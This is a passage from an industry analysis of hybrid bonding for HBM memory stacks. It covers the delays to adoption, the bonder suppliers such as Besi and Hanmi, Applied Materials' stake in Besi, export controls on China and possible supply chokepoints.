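| January 2026 | Some HBM4E, at Samsung | Samsung, via Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | HBM5 for mass adoption, 2029–2030 at SK hynix | Counterpoint, via Lim |
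| July 2026 | 16-high HBM4E at the earliest | ZDNet Korea, via TrendForce |
| August 2026 | Not HBM4E at SK hynix, so HBM5 at the earliest | Tom's Hardware |

The forecasts for HBM4 were wrong, and whether those for HBM4E prove right now depends mainly on Samsung. TrendForce's original forecast for 20-high HBM5 could still be correct, but Chiang reported on 27 August 2026 that process control and cost could delay hybrid bonding beyond the start of HBM5. None of the three companies appears to have changed its public position between September and early December 2026.

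### Why they have waited

Memory makers could wait to adopt hybrid bonding because JEDEC raised the height limit to 775 µm, which left enough room for solder in a 16-high stack. This is the most common explanation for the delay, but it does not explain why Samsung changed its plan. Tom's Hardware describes the limit as rising after Samsung committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025. However, JEDEC had published the HBM4 standard the month before, and its members had reportedly settled on 775 µm more than a year earlier. Samsung would have known that solder could fit when it made the commitment, so it must have changed its plan for another reason.

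Weak demand for tall stacks is a second explanation. On the January earnings call, Samsung described demand for 16-high HBM3E and HBM4 as "very limited" and mass production of either as unnecessary. A company struggling to make a product has a reason to play down demand for it, but other evidence also suggests that demand is weak. In July, an unnamed memory executive told ZDNet Korea that talks with customers about 16-high HBM remained limited and that most HBM4E would be 12-high. Herald Economy, citing TrendForce, reports that Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, an AI processor due in the second half of 2027, but was now considering 8-high HBM4E, or HBM4 in 8-high or 12-high stacks.

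However, the January TrendForce article cites a report that Nvidia had asked for 16-high HBM4 in the second half of 2026, and both SK hynix and Micron have since supplied samples. A customer can test samples without placing a large order, so the reports do not necessarily conflict.

Demand for 16-high stacks would not be enough to force a switch to hybrid bonding, because SK hynix can build them with solder. Memory makers can also add capacity with denser or larger dies, and TrendForce reports that some are choosing larger dies over hybrid bonding.

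Better cooling is a weaker explanation for the delays so far. *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect heat removal to decide the competition in high-capacity HBM. SK hynix's iHBM and Samsung's Heat Path Block are both ways to improve it without changing the joints. But the companies are testing these structures for HBM5, and Lee said that SK hynix cannot add its heat blocks to any generation already in design. The structures therefore cannot have been the reason for keeping solder in HBM4, and they probably had little to do with the decision on HBM4E. They could matter more for HBM5, where they would remove one argument for hybrid bonding.

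The remaining explanations, cost and yield, fit the evidence best. Samsung's reported yield would explain why it abandoned a public commitment even though the height limit had not changed. One SK hynix engineer also named cost as a problem in April, and another named yield in September.

Low yield is especially expensive in a stack, because one bad joint can waste every die in it. At a 10% yield, a manufacturer would use 160 DRAM dies for each good 16-high stack, compared with about 18 at 90%. Micron said in its Hot Chips talk that HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon as ordinary DDR5 memory of the same capacity, and Samsung said in January that customers had booked all of its HBM capacity. While memory is scarce, a manufacturer that switches too early loses sales as well as material.

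New equipment adds to the cost of adopting hybrid bonding. TrendForce noted in its 2024 forecast that a manufacturer buying new machines would also lose some of the advantage it had built up in microbumps. This should weigh most on SK hynix, which has spent years refining MR-MUF. Jiang and Wu report in *Hanmi Semiconductor says hybrid bonders too costly for HBM4, HBM5 production* that Hanmi's chairman dismissed hybrid bonders in July 2025 as too expensive for both generations. Hanmi is a leading seller of the thermocompression machines that hybrid bonders would replace, so its chairman's view deserves less weight than the similar concerns of SK hynix, which buys bonding equipment.

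### The case for eventual adoption

The usual argument for hybrid bonding is that taller stacks will leave no room for solder. Counterpoint regards microbumps as close to their limit beyond about 16 layers, and SK hynix is developing hybrid bonding for stacks taller than that. But if JEDEC sets a height limit of about 900 µm, a 20-high stack would have room for solder and might not need hybrid bonding. The solder would still have to survive four more joining steps than in a 16-high stack, and the extra layers would still trap heat. Those are reasons to prefer hybrid bonding, but they may not justify its cost.

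The number of connections is a harder problem to avoid. Industry observers cited by ZDNet Korea expect the need for hybrid bonding to return as HBM gains many more data lines. The number of data lines is expected to double in HBM5. If the total number of connections also doubled, a 10 µm pitch would have to shrink to about 7 µm to fit them into the same area. Tom's Hardware puts the tightest microbump pitch in the latest memory at around 10 µm and the tightest hybrid bonding pitch in volume production, on logic chips, at 6 µm. A manufacturer could keep the wider pitch by spreading the connections over a larger area, but the extra TSVs would take space from the memory cells.

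Hybrid bonding would increase connection density less in a DRAM stack than some figures for processors suggest. At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC gave figures of about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for hybrid bonding between two chips face to face and about 1,500 for stacking through TSVs. Two chips can face each other without TSVs between them, but in a taller stack signals have to pass through TSVs in the middle dies. The density of TSVs would therefore limit how many of the extra connections HBM could use.

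A third possibility is to put DRAM directly on top of the processor. The chips can then exchange data across their whole surfaces, so the processor's short edges no longer limit the number of connections. Samsung is working on a version called zHBM and promises large gains in bandwidth and power efficiency. The technical case for hybrid bonding is strongest here, because dense connections matter more than in today's HBM. But the memory sits above the hottest chip in the package, and imec's simulation showed that overheating is a serious risk there.

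PieceMakers, a smaller Taiwanese memory designer, may adopt hybrid bonding for DRAM stacks before SK hynix, Samsung and Micron do. Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*, reports that the company plans to ship a DRAM stack hybrid-bonded directly to a processor in 2027. The stack is for devices that run AI models locally, so it would not replace HBM in data centres. It could still show whether a manufacturer can sell hybrid-bonded DRAM stacks at a profit, possibly before Samsung or SK hynix has to decide on HBM5.

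## Who makes the bonding machines, and who could withhold them

Most of the machines that stack HBM today come from South Korea. The leading maker of hybrid bonders is Besi, a Dutch company that works closely with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. A switch to hybrid bonding could therefore create a chokepoint outside Korea, a production step with so few suppliers that one firm or government can hold up everyone else. That depends on how soon memory makers could replace Besi.

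### The makers of TC bonders

Hanmi Semiconductor, based in Incheon, sells more TC bonders for HBM than any other company, with an estimated market share of around 70% in 2025. Its main customers are SK hynix and Micron, while Samsung buys largely from its own subsidiary, SEMES.

For years Hanmi was almost the only supplier to SK hynix. In March 2025 SK hynix also placed large orders with Hanwha Semitech, part of the Korean conglomerate Hanwha. Hanmi had sued Hanwha Semitech for patent infringement in December 2024, and Hanwha Semitech has since responded with its own legal challenge.

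In April 2025, Korean newspapers reported that Hanmi had raised its prices for SK hynix and withdrawn the engineers who serviced its machines there. SK hynix later ordered from both Hanmi and a second supplier. The dispute suggests that even a bonder maker with a very large market share has limited power over a customer that can buy elsewhere. It also suggests that withdrawing service puts pressure on a customer faster than refusing to sell new machines, because a factory can keep running without new machines but needs its existing ones repaired.

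Hanmi has warned of a shortage of TC bonders from 2027. The warning is partly a sales pitch, since Hanmi gains if customers order early, but memory makers are expanding. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron's $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore should start production around 2027, and SK hynix's $3.87 billion plant in Indiana in 2028.

Hanmi also offers an alternative to hybrid bonding, the Wide TC Bonder, which handles larger HBM dies. A larger die has room for more memory cells and more solder connections at the current spacing, so a manufacturer could add capacity and data lines without more layers or finer joints. But wider stacks take up more of the processor's edge, where space is already short.

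### Besi's orders

Besi reported orders of €342.6 million for the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. That total covers all its machines, including ordinary equipment for attaching chips. *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports, from Besi's 22 October release, that 23 customers had ordered more than 215 hybrid bonding systems in total, up from 18 customers and more than 150 systems in February (Besi, 2026). Customers therefore ordered roughly 65 systems in nine months, compared with about 150 in all the years before.

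Most of these machines are for processors, but Besi reported in its October release that an unnamed "leading memory customer" had ordered both hybrid bonders and Besi's TC Next thermocompression machines to develop current and future HBM. Buying both lets the customer put off choosing between them. It also means that Besi could take business from Hanmi even if HBM makers keep using solder.

Equipment orders are weak evidence that a memory maker will adopt hybrid bonding soon. Tom's Hardware attributes a rise of more than 60% in Besi's hybrid bonding orders in the second half of 2025 to early bookings for HBM4 production lines, but HBM4 then went into production with solder. SK hynix's reported order in March 2026 for a system from Applied and Besi was small, worth roughly 20 billion won (about €12 million), or less than 4% of what Besi alone booked in the third quarter.

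Some forecasts of Besi's hybrid bonding sales also look too high. Tom's Hardware cites analysts who expected about €476 million in 2026. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q2-26 and H1-26 Results* (2026) reports first-half revenue of €434.7 million. With the third quarter and the company's guidance for the fourth, revenue for the year comes to about €1 billion, so hybrid bonding would have to supply nearly half of it to meet the forecast. Yet Besi says this year's growth in its computing business came mainly from photonics and data centre work and only "to a lesser extent" from hybrid bonding.

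### Applied Materials and the ownership of Besi

Applied Materials makes tools for the steps before and after bonding, including polishing and surface preparation. It has worked with Besi since 2020, and in late 2025 the two launched Kinex, which combines surface preparation, die-to-wafer bonding and measurement in one system. By February 2026 a leading logic chipmaker had installed six integrated lines containing 30 Besi bonders.

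An integrated line leaves less time for dust to settle on a prepared surface. It also makes the bonder harder to replace, because a customer that changes one part of the line may have to adjust the others.

Applied Materials bought 9% of Besi in April 2025 (Applied Materials, 2025). In March 2026, Reuters reported that Besi was fielding takeover interest and had held talks with Lam Research, another large American equipment maker (Vinn and Crowley, 2026). Two of its unnamed sources also listed Applied as a possible bidder. According to one source, the talks had paused when President Trump's attempts to control Greenland raised tensions with the European Union, and had then resumed. A foreign buyer would have needed to pass a Dutch national security review.

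So far the result has been a larger minority stake. In October Applied arranged to raise its holding in Besi to about 20%. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026) reports that Applied does not intend to go further or seek a board seat. secwatch.observer's summary of Applied's regulatory filing, *Applied Materials to lift Besi stake to ~20% via accelerated share purchase* (2026), adds that delivery of the shares depended on a US antitrust review.

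Applied's 20% stake does not let it decide which customers Besi serves, but it does make a takeover by Lam harder, since Lam would have to persuade Applied to sell or accept a competitor as a large shareholder. Applied and Besi's partnership now also covers thermocompression, so Applied is no longer relying only on hybrid bonding.

### The challengers

SEMES is developing a hybrid bonder that, much like Kinex, combines plasma treatment, cleaning, bonding and inspection in one machine. Its head of research, Do Hyun-ho, said in July 2026 that he expected such machines to come into full use from HBM5 onward (권, 2026, *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용"*). He said the main technical problems include controlling voids and copper contamination. SEMES is working on the machine with a customer, and its parent company, Samsung, is an obvious first buyer.

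Hanwha Semitech is developing hybrid bonders with SK hynix. Tom's Hardware gives 2027 as the target for commercial use in HBM, but that now looks early because SK hynix has ruled out hybrid bonding for HBM4E. Hanmi is also preparing a hybrid bonder, although its chairman considers such machines too expensive for HBM4 and HBM5.

Outside Korea, Singapore-based ASMPT has partnered with Austria's EV Group, which specialises in bonding whole wafers. ASMPT is already a large maker of thermocompression machines. Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026) describes bulk orders from packaging companies, but those machines attach processors to substrates and do not stack HBM.

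ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, may also enter the market. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!*, infer from ASML's patent filings, a news report and its product roadmap that it is working on a die-to-wafer bonder. They expect ASML to have an advantage in alignment and particle control and to sell first to makers of logic chips. ASML has not announced such a machine.

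Newcomers may find it easier to sell bonders for HBM than for logic. Besi has built a prototype that places dies to within 50 nm, but HBM pads spaced 10 µm apart can tolerate errors many times larger. Besi's lead in accuracy therefore matters less in HBM than its experience of running bonders in volume without contaminating the dies.

Samsung is reportedly planning a line of about 50 hybrid bonders and considering Korean suppliers for it. That is about three-quarters of the number of systems that all of Besi's customers ordered in the first nine months of 2026. If the order went to SEMES or another Korean company, Besi would lose much of the new business that investors expect from HBM.

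### How many stacks a machine can make

Besi rates its Chameo bonder at nearly 2,000 placements an hour, and the Kinex system manages about 1,600. A 16-high stack needs sixteen placements, because the base dies are already on the wafer:

maximum stacks per hour = placements per hour ÷ 16

This gives at most 125 stacks an hour for a Chameo bonder and 100 for Kinex.

Real output would be lower because machines stop for cleaning, maintenance and wafer changes, and because dies only a few tens of micrometres thick need slower handling than the sturdier dies used in many logic products. Some finished stacks also fail. If 99% of joints succeeded, about 85% of 16-high stacks would survive bonding, which would lower the maximum from 125 good stacks an hour to 106 before counting stoppages.

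Even so, a memory maker would not need many machines. If Samsung's 50 bonders ran around the clock at an average of half their rated speed, and 85% of the stacks were usable, the line would produce about 23 million stacks a year, enough for 2.9 million processors with eight stacks each. At a quarter of the rated speed, it would still produce more than 11 million stacks.

A manufacturer could buy spare bonding machines in advance for much less than a new memory factory costs. A supplier that later refused to sell more machines would slow the manufacturer's expansion more than its existing production, unless the supplier also withheld parts and service.

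### What export controls cover

In practice, government controls matter mostly for China, because the United States is trying to limit its access to advanced AI hardware. American controls apply much more clearly to HBM than to the machines that bond it.

In December 2024 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of HBM with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. SK hynix's HBM3 provides 717 GB per second from an area of about 106 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB per second per square millimetre, so the restriction covers HBM3 and every later generation. It also applies to HBM made in South Korea, because production there relies on American technology.

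The same rule added many types of chipmaking equipment to the control list, but apparently neither TC bonders nor hybrid bonders. An exporter might still need a licence, because the United States restricts the supply of equipment for making advanced chips in China even when the equipment is not on a list. The rule classes DRAM dies with more than 3,000 TSVs as advanced chips, and HBM4 has more than 20,000. It is less clear how the restriction applies to a plant that only stacks finished dies.

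The Netherlands introduced its own licensing rules for chipmaking machines in 2023 and extended them in 2024 and 2025. They cover certain lithography, deposition and inspection machines but do not appear to cover hybrid bonders. Besi still earns revenue in China, although its results do not show which machines it sells there.

South Korea classes know-how for making and assembling advanced DRAM as national core technology and controls its transfer abroad. As of 2025, it did not appear to specifically ban sales of TC bonders to China.

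Any of the three governments could add bonders to its export-control list, as the Dutch government did with inspection machines in 2025. Either the American or the Dutch government could block a sale of Kinex, because the system contains machines from both countries. The American government may also be able to restrict Besi's other bonders if they contain enough American parts or technology.

### What Chinese toolmakers offer

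Chinese companies have begun to offer machines for several of the same steps. Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, has launched one hybrid bonder for joining whole wafers and another for joining single dies to a wafer. *중 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박, 2026) cites Naura's half-year report as saying that the die-to-wafer machine has reached the stage of customer use. This does not establish that anyone uses it for HBM or in volume.

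Hwatsing, which specialises in polishing machines, has supplied some of its advanced models to the HBM line of a major Chinese memory maker. In the first half of 2026 it also shipped the first of a new type of machine for thinning advanced memory wafers. AMEC is best known for etching equipment, but Chinese customers are also trialling its plasma tool for cutting wafers into dies. The company aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years.

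China has a strong reason to pursue hybrid bonding, because stacking older chips could partly make up for its lack of the most advanced lithography. But Tom's Hardware notes that no Chinese foundry has demonstrated mass production of memory hybrid-bonded to logic. A ban on foreign bonders would probably slow Chinese HBM makers now and matter less as Naura's machine improves. It would also give them more reason to buy from Naura.

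### Is the bonder a chokepoint?

| | TC bonders | Hybrid bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Established suppliers | Hanmi, SEMES, Hanwha Semitech, ASMPT | Besi, mainly for logic |
| Proven in volume HBM production | Yes | No |
| Challengers in HBM | Besi | SEMES, Hanwha Semitech, Hanmi, ASMPT with EV Group |
| Main governments with jurisdiction | South Korea, Singapore | Netherlands, United States |

Hybrid bonding has fewer suppliers. No company has yet proved a hybrid bonder in volume HBM production, but Besi is closest because its machines are already used in volume production of logic chips.

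Replacing Besi would probably take years. Applied and Besi launched Kinex about five years after their partnership began. A challenger already developing a machine with a memory maker should need less time, but the memory maker would still have to retune its process and repeat its reliability tests. SK hynix wants stacks to last three to five years, and even accelerated ageing tests take months.

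If a memory maker had moved to hybrid bonding with HBM4, it would have had little alternative to Besi. By HBM5, a memory maker may be able to choose between Besi and at least one Korean supplier. Each delay gives the Korean companies more time to catch up, so Besi is most likely to control a chokepoint if a memory maker switches early.

Control of hybrid bonders would give governments less additional leverage than the table suggests. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron already depend on American equipment to etch and deposit the layers of their DRAM, and on ASML for advanced lithography, so the United States and the Netherlands could disrupt memory production today without controlling any bonders. South Korea would lose more leverage, because Micron now relies heavily on Hanmi's machines and would depend less on Korea if it bought bonders from Besi.

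### Other steps that could hold up production

Other parts of a hybrid bonding line may be harder to obtain or run than the bonder. A memory maker that loses stacks to poor polishing or dust would gain little from buying more bonders.

Much of this problem is know-how. Memory makers already own polishing and cleaning machines for making ordinary DRAM, but they have to learn to hold copper to within a few nanometres across every wafer. No supplier can simply withhold that skill, but Applied's experience with both polishing and bonding makes it a valuable partner and could give it more influence over HBM than its stake in Besi does.

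Inspection is another weak point, because current tools are slow or imprecise at the scale of hybrid bonds. Until better tools work at production speed, a manufacturer may discover a bad layer only after it has stacked good dies on top.

Patents could also cause delays. Adeia, an American company that owns many bonding patents, sued AMD in 2025, alleging that the hybrid bonding in AMD's 3D V-Cache processors infringes ten of those patents. A memory maker without a licence could face a similar claim, whichever company built its bonder. Such disputes often end in a payment, so patents are more likely to raise the cost of hybrid-bonded HBM than to stop its production.
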